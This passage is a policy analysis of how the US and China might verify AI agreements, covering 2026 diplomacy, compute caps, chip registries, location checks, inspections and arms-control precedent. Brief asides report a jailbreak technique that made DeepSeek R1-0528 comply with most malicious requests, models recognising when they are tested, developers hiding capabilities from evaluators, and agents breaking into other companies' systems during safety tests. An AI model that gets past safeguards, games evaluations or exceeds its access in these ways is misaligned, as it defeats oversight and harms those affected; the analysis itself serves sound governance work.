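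This arrangement lets trade negotiators offer chips or tariff cuts in exchange for concessions on AI, but it also means a quarrel over chips can stall talks on safety. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. Three days before Trump and Xi met again in November, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting computing power abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

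### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that in the next stage he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.

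Such an exchange would be a first step towards a rule on pre-release testing, since two states must agree on a test before they can verify it. American officials might learn, for example, how Chinese laboratories check whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not whether a particular laboratory had run that check on a particular model or what it found.

The United States can already test some Chinese models without Chinese permission, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites one such test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

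Beijing cannot examine leading American models in the same way, because most are closed and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access from China. The American advantage may not last, since Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary. It also helps little with a rule on testing before release, because CAISI can download a model only after its public release.

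Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the official Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Washington had not yet published its own summary. The reported remarks do not mention how either side would check the other.

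The two governments then scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from practices to obligations, which a verifier can check. Abiri is a commentator, so the article shows that the subject can be discussed in the Chinese press but doesn't show that any official supports it.

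Most American specialists quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) had modest hopes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each side passes on limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding restraints. He named two subjects for these exchanges, the risk of losing control of a model and models that recognise when they are being tested.

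James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, saying that the countries perceive the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. The lack of data is partly an argument for modest verification. If the two states declared their large data centers and let satellites confirm the list, negotiators would have some of that data before they discussed any limits.

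### "We can't verify"

A week before the Washington summit, David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, argued on Fox News against relying on Chinese promises. He said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that, unlike with the Soviet Union, the United States could not check whether China kept any commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

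Sacks is right about some commitments. Harack and colleagues, who are far more optimistic about verification, agree that nobody can yet verify rules on what data centers compute. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would be especially hard to enforce, because a violator could exceed it in a few months at a site that satellites would probably miss.

But his claim is too broad, because it covers every possible commitment. A cap of 10²⁷ operations would be easier to enforce, because analysts would have a good chance of finding a site large enough to exceed it within a year, unless the state had disguised the site well. A promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models would be even easier to check, since anyone with an internet connection can see published weights.

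The comparison with the Soviet Union also supports a different conclusion from the one Sacks drew. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union either, but the two sides spent decades developing ways to count missiles and watch factory gates, and better methods made more agreements possible. If what states can verify depends on how much work they put in, then "we can't verify" is also a reason to do the work. Engineers can build and test verification equipment while American companies carry on as before, so the work is possible even if, as Sacks might argue, the United States cannot wait for it.

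His remark expresses doubt about Chinese compliance but leaves open whether the United States would admit Chinese inspectors. Trump came closer to refusing after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at one to two years. He may have meant sharing technology, but any inspection inside a data center or laboratory would also involve opening up to the other side. He added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Bessent had taken the same position that month, saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*.

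Trump's objection depends on the size of the American lead. In May, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores by early October, down from 9 percent in May. These figures suggest that Trump's reason for keeping American laboratories closed could weaken during his own term, but they do not refute him, because a percentage on a benchmark does not convert into months.

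Trump has been firmer about international regulators. In his APEC speech, he said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. In 2025, Washington had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. This position would probably rule out an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA while he is in office, but it does not rule out checks that two states carry out on each other. The START treaties worked that way, with American and Russian inspectors and no international agency.

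### What China has rejected

Several American officials have said that China does not want to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi was more guarded at the White House, saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

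China came closest to a rejection on 14 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. China's Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's remarks a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had also asked the United States to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. Because his plan would slow both countries and hold China back further, Beijing's response does not show how it would receive a proposal with equal terms.

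Equal terms might not be enough for China to accept a freeze. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, has said that China would never allow any country to dominate AI. A freeze that left American companies ahead would conflict with that aim even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. Gao holds no negotiating post and his statement commits China to nothing, but Chinese negotiators would have an obvious reason to raise the same point.

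Chinese officials have also appealed to "digital sovereignty", so far to defend a country's right to choose its partners and its AI models. Sajid (2026) reports for the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian urged respect for the digital sovereignty of all countries on 19 August. Lin was answering a question about an American plan to warn other governments against joining AI initiatives that Washington considered incompatible with its own. He did not mention inspections, so his answer should not be read as a refusal of them, though the phrase could easily become an argument against foreign inspectors.

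China's main institutional initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit as a body that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Sajid describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and mentions no power to inspect its members. WAICO would also have difficulty verifying a deal between China and the United States, the two main AI powers, because the United States would be unlikely to accept a body that China had designed and hosted.

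People and outlets with ties to the Chinese state have been more forthcoming than the ministries. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to state media, said substantive talks could begin only after the United States demonstrated that its safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies".

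That condition comes closer than the other remarks to a demand for verification. A demonstration would require evidence, some of it from inside American companies. The post did not specify what would count. A published audit might be enough, or the condition may have been meant to be impossible for Washington to meet. American negotiators could easily find out by offering to explain how outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI and asking for a comparable account of Chinese practice.

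China's security services have reason to want such evidence. In an article published the same month, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, singled out powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI as a potential threat to China's critical infrastructure. A state with that fear would benefit from knowing what the next American model can do, but it would also be wary of letting American officials or devices into its own data centers. The September fact sheet commits both countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The phrase is standard diplomatic language, but a scheme in which only Chinese sites reported to foreigners would be hard to reconcile with it.

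### Europe, Britain and the countries in between

The European Union and Britain have gone further than either superpower in examining foreign developers. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests them. But only companies with commercial or reputational reasons to cooperate have accepted these checks, and the American government made no concessions. European and British officials could still contribute technical experience, because they have had to work out how to test models they did not build.

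The United States and China have both been gathering partners. The American initiative Pax Silica brings together countries including Japan, Britain and Australia to cooperate on AI supply chains, and in November the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed a joint declaration on AI. Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when a reporter asked about that declaration. These groups concern supply and influence, so membership shows whom a country wants to work with but not whether it would open a data center to foreign officials.

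The split would complicate verification in countries that host chips for both sides. Malaysia, for example, plans to collect chip and electricity records that a verifier of an American-Chinese agreement would want, because Chinese companies rent computing power in the region. If sharing these records with one country would damage Malaysia's relations with the other, its government would have good reason not to share them with either.

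UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that in November Australia's prime minister and China's premier agreed to set up their own AI dialogue on safety, governance and applications. Like the American dialogue, it provides for an exchange of views. If talks between Washington and Beijing stalled, a country in contact with both, like Australia, could try a modest check on a small scale, such as comparing test results for the same published model.

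### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. The letter asked the government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the signatories claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down would help.

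The signatories ask for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown. Verification equipment would be an obvious candidate, though the sentence IFP quotes mentions no mechanism. IFP complains that the request could cover many different policies and that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. The signatories wrote as individuals, so the letter does not commit their employers.

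IFP's own report is much more specific. It proposes that CAISI lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes of verification technology, provide hardware on which others can test them, and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data center. American intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without anyone's consent. The report also recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to "prepare verification measures", the subject that the September wording leaves out. IFP is a think tank, and neither government has adopted this last recommendation.

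Much of the disagreement about network taps, sealed clusters and power meters concerns whether they would work against a determined cheat in an operating data center, and nobody has built one to test this. A demonstration data center would help settle the question. If it were open to foreign visitors, Chinese engineers could attack the equipment themselves instead of relying on American assurances.

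Pacing, as IFP defines it, would be difficult to verify even with good equipment. The policy would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies that crossed them to shift resources towards serving customers or making AI safer. Suppose a company moved 30,000 of its 100,000 chips from automated research to serving customers. Its chip count would not change, and its power use might not either. Many of the chips would be running a finished model in both jobs, so a detector for training would miss much of the difference. A verifier would have to examine what the model had been asked to do, which requires internal records or a system that can re-run them. Checking compliance would therefore expose more than checking a cap on computing, even though pacing is the less restrictive policy.

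### Amodei's essay and the other developers

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", while also urging the United States to slow China's progress. In a television interview before the Washington summit, he described the long-term aim as a joint "speed limit on the rate of AI progress" and said reaching one would probably be very difficult. The Associated Press, which reports both the essay and the interview, does not quote him on how either country would verify such a limit.

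Verifying a speed limit would differ from verifying a cap because the verifier would have to measure how much each new model improved on the last, including models that a company uses only internally. No test can yet establish the most that a model can do, so a developer could appear to comply by holding back a model's best performance. States might instead limit computation, which is easier to count, and accept that better algorithms would gradually allow more capable models within the same limit.

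The larger difficulty is that Anthropic wants both dialogue with China and a lead over it. Its May paper supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, but argues that this is most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage, and hopes that policy can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Trump treats the American lead as a reason not to open up, whereas Anthropic treats it as a source of influence over China. Both arguments have a similar result for Beijing. If both countries slowed to the same speed, the gap between them would stay as it was when the agreement began.

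This also affects how China would see the verification tools. A registry that confirms compliance with a treaty could also help the United States enforce its export controls, and IFP recommends stronger chip controls in the same report that calls for preparing verification with China. The two goals are compatible, but a Chinese official asked to disclose where the country's chips are would want to know whether the information would be used to verify the treaty or to enforce the controls. A treaty could address this concern by restricting how each side uses the data, or by granting some relief from the controls in exchange for it.

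OpenAI, whose position is similar to Anthropic's, has described protecting the American lead as a national security imperative and has also called for cooperation with China on safety. According to IFP, Sam Altman, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI development. These statements support a goal, but they do not establish whether OpenAI would let a Chinese-approved device copy the traffic in its data centers. Google and Meta have disclosed that their agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests. They would be among the sources of any American incident reports, but they made these disclosures voluntarily and not under any international rule.

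Chinese laboratories would have to do more before a foreign verifier could rely on their records. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them, and a laboratory may run tests without publishing them. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed would still have to begin by asking the Chinese side which tests its laboratories already run and who sees the results.

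## How the order by intrusiveness compares with the order by acceptability

Governments have accepted the least intrusive checks most readily and the most intrusive ones least readily, but their acceptance of the checks in between has not followed the order of intrusiveness.

The evidence on which checks the US and Chinese governments would accept from each other is mostly indirect. It comes from nuclear treaties, export controls and companies' dealings with their own regulators, because the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September involve no verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings between rivals.

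### The mechanisms in rising order of access

The table starts with checks that outsiders can make alone and ends with one that would give them control of the machines. An asterisk marks a judgement made where no published rating exists. The order of the rows is also a judgement. The ratings without asterisks come from Avellar and Grunewald, who considered only export controls, and from Ansari's grades of technical readiness.

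| Mechanism | Consent needed from | What it exposes | Assurance | Readiness | United States | China | Developers and chip companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nobody | Buildings, cooling, construction | Medium for large undisguised sites, low for others* | In use* | Accepted in nuclear treaties | Signed a test-ban treaty that protects them; not in force | Often publicise their own sites |
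| Informants | The informant | Anything the informant knows | Unpredictable* | In use for other offences* | Senate passed rewards for tips to American officials | No known position | No known position |
| Electricity records | Utility or host state | Power use over time | Low alone* | Records exist; access does not* | No known position | No known position | No known position |
| Customer checks | Seller and buyer | Owners, customers, intended use | Medium | Established | Requires them for large foreign rentals | Threatened countermeasures | Must comply with American rules |
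| Chip registry | Chip owners and host state | Each owner's capacity and sites | High for new chips, low for old ones* | Partial records exist* | June bill text would allow one for exports | No known position | Some approved foreign sites keep logs |
| Location checks | Chip owner and chipmaker | Distance from a server | High across borders; low within a country* | Novel | Proposed only for chips abroad | Denounced the American bills | Nvidia resisted, then imposed its own system |
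| Network taps and power meters | Site owner and host state | Hashes, activity levels | Possibly high, but unproven* | Parts tested, not the whole* | No known position | No known position | No known position |
| On-chip metering and attestation | Chip owner and chipmaker | Agreed facts about the work | High only if both sides trust the chip* | Requires R&D | No known position | Suspicious of hidden functions in Nvidia chips | Nvidia sells attestation to customers |
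| Visits to declared sites | Site owner and host state | Layout, equipment, customer labels | High | Established | Visits foreign chip buyers; has admitted missile inspectors | No known position on data centers | Foreign buyers admit American officials |
| Challenge inspections | Host state, in advance | Anything at a suspected site | High if inspectors know where to look* | In use for nuclear sites* | Proposed them for missiles, then backed away | No known position on data centers | No known position |
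| Tests before release | Developer | The model's behaviour | Medium; can miss hidden abilities* | In use* | Tests models by agreement | Its own regulators can inspect public services | Anthropic and OpenAI admit American testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Code, records, staff knowledge | Medium within the agreed access* | First pilots* | Trump has spoken against opening up to China | No known position on foreign evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators they chose |
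| Remote off-switch | Chip owner and chipmaker | Little, but gives an outsider control | High if the hardware resists attack* | Requires R&D; speculative politically | June bill text neither requires nor forbids it | Questioned Nvidia about backdoors | Nvidia opposes it |

If the rows were ordered by acceptability instead, satellites would stay at the top. The United States promised in two treaties not to interfere with them, but one of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, according to *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, an IPG-Journal article in German on arms control for AI. The off-switch would stay at the bottom. Visits and tests before release would move up because governments and companies already allow some version of them. Location checks would move far down, even though they reveal only a distance. Taps and meters have no clear place because neither government has taken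 a position on them.

Some of this mismatch depends on what governments have been asked to accept. American lawmakers have written location checks into bills, which gave Beijing something to denounce. The United States is not known to have asked to send inspectors into Chinese data centers, and Beijing might reject such a request just as firmly. Visits are more familiar than location checks, but this record doesn't show that China prefers them.

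### Why a state that complies might still refuse

A state may have good reasons to refuse a check even if it has broken no rule. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with an argument in five steps:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain from an agreement to limit them.
2. Either side might gain even more by cheating in secret. The agreement will last only if each side is likely enough to detect cheating by the other.
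3. With enough access, inspectors can make detection as likely as necessary.
4. The same access can reveal other things, such as weak defences, that would help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race.
5. If a state would have to reveal more to prove compliance than it can safely reveal, no agreement is possible.

Without the fourth step, Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because a state that has nothing to lose from inspections can allow more of them.

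The model also gives the minimum chance of detection. If we leave out the cost of cheating and the lower value of future gains, a state will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects it in that period if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer the state for complying, and G is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is punished. If λ is 10 percent and G is five times S, τ must be at least 44 percent. If G is 7.5 times S, τ must be at least 72 percent. A government that expects a forbidden AI model to give its rival a large advantage will therefore demand more access than one that expects a modest advantage.

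This problem had serious consequences in Iraq in the 1990s. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which had infiltrated inspection teams, was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he blocked inspectors mainly to protect himself. By the same logic, a Chinese refusal to open a data center would be weak evidence of a forbidden training run.

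Negotiators can sometimes reduce what an inspection exposes. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but its officials later concluded they could not accept such inspections at American sites. In the second round, the United States proposed a sensor at one Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union dropped its long-standing opposition to inspections, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

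AI companies have another reason for caution, because an evaluator who reads training code may learn a method that a rival could use at once. Counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to harm a secretive state more than an open one, because less about it is already public. Identical visits to American and Chinese data centers might therefore burden the two countries unequally.

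Other specialists put more weight on politics. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) considers domestic and international politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and IPG-Journal makes a similar claim about AI. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because they demand inspections that would be unsafe to accept in return. The Soviet reversal fits both views. Soviet leaders reassessed the security risk when they decided that their military had opposed inspections more to hide its incompetence than to protect its strength, but that reassessment required a change of political judgement.

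### Whether inspectors can separate the forbidden from the permitted

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how this problem varies with two features of a technology: how easily outsiders can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

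| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements based on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

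A large data center is easy to recognise, but its exterior does not show whether the chips inside are doing forbidden work. The same chips might also serve both a bank and an army. By both measures, AI computing seems to belong with cyber weapons and drones. That would be discouraging, because the only agreement in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. But Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their study, so applying their theory to AI chips goes beyond the cases they tested.

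The size of the compute cap also matters. A violator would need a site of around 100 MW to exceed 10²⁷ operations within a year, so inspectors enforcing that cap could focus on a limited number of large buildings, many built mainly for AI. With a cap of 10²⁴, they would also have to cover sites of about 0.1 MW, where they would encounter the secrets of far more ordinary businesses.

States can also make a technology's military uses easier to separate from its civilian ones. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles that would have included inspections of Soviet space-launch sites, because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and no longer looked like space rockets, so the superpowers could limit them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman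 give more credit to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the missiles mattered independently.

For AI, states could require companies to train their largest models at dedicated sites that do no military work, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. Companies would lose some flexibility, because they could no longer move chips freely between training models and serving customers.

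### Why location checks meet more resistance than visits

Concern over who controls the device explains Nvidia's behaviour fairly well. The software it later imposed on foreign cloud companies collects much more than the location checks it had resisted, so the amount of information can't have been its main objection. Political pressure may also have changed its position. Chinese officials have a different worry about control, because an American company makes the chips and American law could change what the software does. A host also cannot fully examine a modern chip the way it can examine an inspector's camera before letting it into the building.

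If control is the main problem, Cankaya's network taps could be more acceptable than location checks, because each side would need to trust only its own processors. Neither government has said whether it agrees.

States have more reason to refuse a location check if it could lead to a shut-off, which could happen if lawmakers later required a licence that uses the same built-in key. A visit gives nobody that kind of control. But states have also refused checks that posed no such risk. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few military supplies it had.

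Equal parties accept verification more readily when it binds both of them. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, whereas the American location bills cover only chips abroad. But some parties accept verification that isn't mutual. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted stricter inspections than the nuclear powers did, and foreign data centers admit American officials because they want American chips. A mutual burden also doesn't guarantee acceptance. The United States rejected mutual inspections between the wars, reasoning that visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out".

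Precedent is a limited explanation because it supports both ends of the ranking. Panda warns that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, while arms-control treaties let rival states check each other. Checks between rivals have ranged from the very intrusive inspections of the 1987 missile treaty to the entirely remote sensors of the nuclear test-ban treaty. Precedent also offers little guidance on China because, according to IPG-Journal, nuclear states other than the United States and Russia do not allow inspections like those under New START.

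Control and a mutual burden seem to explain acceptability better than precedent does, but the American proposals can't test this cleanly because they combine a device made by a rival's company, a possible way to shut it off, a burden on only one side, and a method with no treaty precedent. A reciprocal offer would help separate these explanations. If Washington offered to let China check chips in American data centers in the same way and Beijing still objected, the one-sided burden could not be the main obstacle.

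### How harmless reports can add up to a secret

The ranking treats each mechanism separately, but a treaty would use several at once. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that an analyst could combine reports that are harmless on their own. A series of signed statements about chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with power data, satellite images and job advertisements, the same statements might show when its next model is due. A state also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data its rival has stored.

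For example, suppose a registry lists 100,000 H100s at a site, a declaration gives a training run's size as 10²⁷ operations, and a power meter shows that the run lasted 200 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.73 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, so the developer achieved

10²⁷ ÷ (1.73 × 10²⁷) ≈ 58 percent utilisation

That is well above the 40 percent assumed so far, and a competitor would want to know how the developer did it. None of the three reports reveals this figure on its own.

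Daley thinks this danger can reinforce itself. A state that fears espionage provides less data, so its rival is less certain that the state is complying. Critics within the rival state then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Better analysis tools can worsen the problem because they extract secrets as well as detect violations. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can confirm that a report reveals only whether the state is complying.

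Privacy-preserving designs aim to do this. In the example, a program could report only that the run was below the cap, so nobody could calculate the utilisation. Harack describes a stronger version for rival states. It works much like Cankaya's scheme, but the checking would take place in a neutral data center overseen by both sides. The verifier could also keep its tests secret, so the prover could not prepare for them.

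These designs answer only part of Daley's objection. They can limit what one channel reveals, but they cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining that output with information from elsewhere. The timing of even a yes-or-no report can reveal when a run ended. Harack also concedes that existing confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, was not designed to resist great powers. Daley cites a method that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown that an entire treaty system could withstand a hostile state.

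Still, rivals already use satellite images and job advertisements without a treaty, so the treaty's reports should be judged by how much more rivals could learn by adding them. Negotiators could reduce that amount by making reports less frequent or less precise, or by limiting how long each side keeps them. Daley proposes testing for leaks from repeated questions and combined data before states commit to a system.

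### Three inspections or seven

A government cannot determine by technical means how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed on inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only ones that required these inspections.

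A simple example shows why science could not settle the dispute. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year, ten of them were secret tests, and an inspection always identified a test correctly. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three inspections would have a 50 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have an 81 percent chance. The calculation does not show whether 81 percent is enough, or whether the higher chance justifies four more visits by possible spies.

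Opponents of a ban could also point to ways of evading it, such as muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in a given place or what other traces it would leave. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters pointed to its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, in which some critics will treat every imaginable way of evading an agreement as proof that it can't be verified.

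The number of checks needed to verify a compute cap depends on the same choice. The earlier figure of about 380 checks a year would give the verifier a 95 percent chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations among the work of 100,000 H100s. A 99 percent chance would require about 580 checks, and a 50 percent chance only about 90. Engineers can calculate these figures, but governments have to decide how much risk of missing a violation they can accept. In 1987, the United States accepted missile inspections even though it knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

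## Which combinations could be accepted, and how much assurance they would give

A violator needs only one way around an agreement, so a set of checks is roughly as reliable as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues use this idea to test combinations of checks. They argue that to be confident that a state has kept a rule on large-scale AI, a verifier has to establish four things:

1. The work that the prover declared took place as described.
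2. That work complied with the rule.
3. The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. No undeclared cluster is large enough to break the rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier would catch 95 percent of forbidden runs in declared data centers but only 20 percent in hidden ones. A careful violator would use a hidden data center, so the agreement's effective detection rate would be 20 percent, and better devices in the declared data centers would not raise it.

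The table applies this reasoning to four packages of checks, ordered from least to most access. The entries are judgements and assume that each package works as designed.

| Package | Declaring large runs | Cap on training | Testing before release | Largest violation it could miss | Earliest start | Closest stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitoring and incident notices | Finds some undeclared sites, but not runs | Low assurance | None | Any run at a known data center | Now | Both states have agreed to an incident channel |
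| Declarations, registry and location checks | Shows whether a declared run was possible | Low, except for owners with few chips | None | Any run that registered chips can perform | About a year for exported chips | American bills cover chips abroad; China has denounced them |
| The same, with workload monitoring and challenge inspections | High at declared sites | High at declared sites; lower overall as the cap falls | Partial | A run on 10,000 to 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents | Inspections within a year; devices after several years' work | No known offer from either state |
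| All large clusters in monitored sites | High for chips that inspectors have found | High for chips that inspectors have found | Partial | A run on chips hidden before the agreement began | Inspectors almost at once; gathering the chips takes longer | Trump has rejected slowing down |

### Outside monitoring and incident notices

The United States and China already have most of this package. Each has satellites, and in September they agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. After the September summit, China said that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks compares this statement with the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites cannot check whether either commitment is being kept.

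The largest violation this package could miss might happen at a site that satellites can already see, so the smallest site they can find is a poor guide to what could be missed. At 40 percent utilisation, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ operations in 19 days, and the site would look no different from above. An informant might expose the violation, but a verifier cannot count on having one.

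Outside monitoring therefore cannot verify any of the three rules by itself, but it is better suited to promises about buildings. For example, two states could agree to build no new site above 1,000 MW, and satellites would give fairly good assurance as long as nobody disguised the construction. Neither government is known to have proposed such a promise.

### Declarations, a registry and location checks

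With a registry, the verifier can identify which owners could break a rule. At 40 percent utilisation, an owner needs about 800 H100s to perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. If the registry is complete, the verifier could set aside owners with far fewer chips and concentrate on the rest, unless several of the smaller owners might pool their chips.

For larger owners, a registry shows only how much computing they could do. A company with 10,000 registered H100s could declare one small run and spend about 290 days of the same year on a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, while every chip stayed in its declared building and passed every location check. The package does make hidden sites harder to supply, because new chips sent to them would have to disappear from the records. Declarations also help informants, since an employee who knows that a signed figure is false has something definite to report.

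Parts of this package could start within about a year, because some location checks need only new software. The package requires only modest access, but the United States and China are further from agreeing on it than that would suggest. Both governments could consider it only if it registered chips in the United States as well as abroad, and American officials have not offered that.

### Adding workload monitoring and challenge inspections

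Network taps, power sensors and sealed clusters for re-running work would let a verifier check declarations and caps at declared data centers. They could also support a testing rule by confirming that evaluators had examined the real model. Somebody would still have to choose good tests, and *Summary*, a verification guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

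A violator would then have more reason to use a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and how much this matters depends on the cap. If inspectors reached a hidden site 60 days after a forbidden run began, 10,000 H100s would already have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is double a cap of 10²⁵ but 2 percent of a cap of 10²⁷. With 100,000 hidden chips, the violator would have completed about a fifth of a run at the higher cap.

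Ambiguous evidence would slow the inspectors further. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific problem, and then demand more intrusive checks limited to it. After that, it could demand a temporary pause at the cluster or impose partial penalties. These steps give an honest state a chance to explain a broken sensor, but a dishonest state could use each one to gain time.

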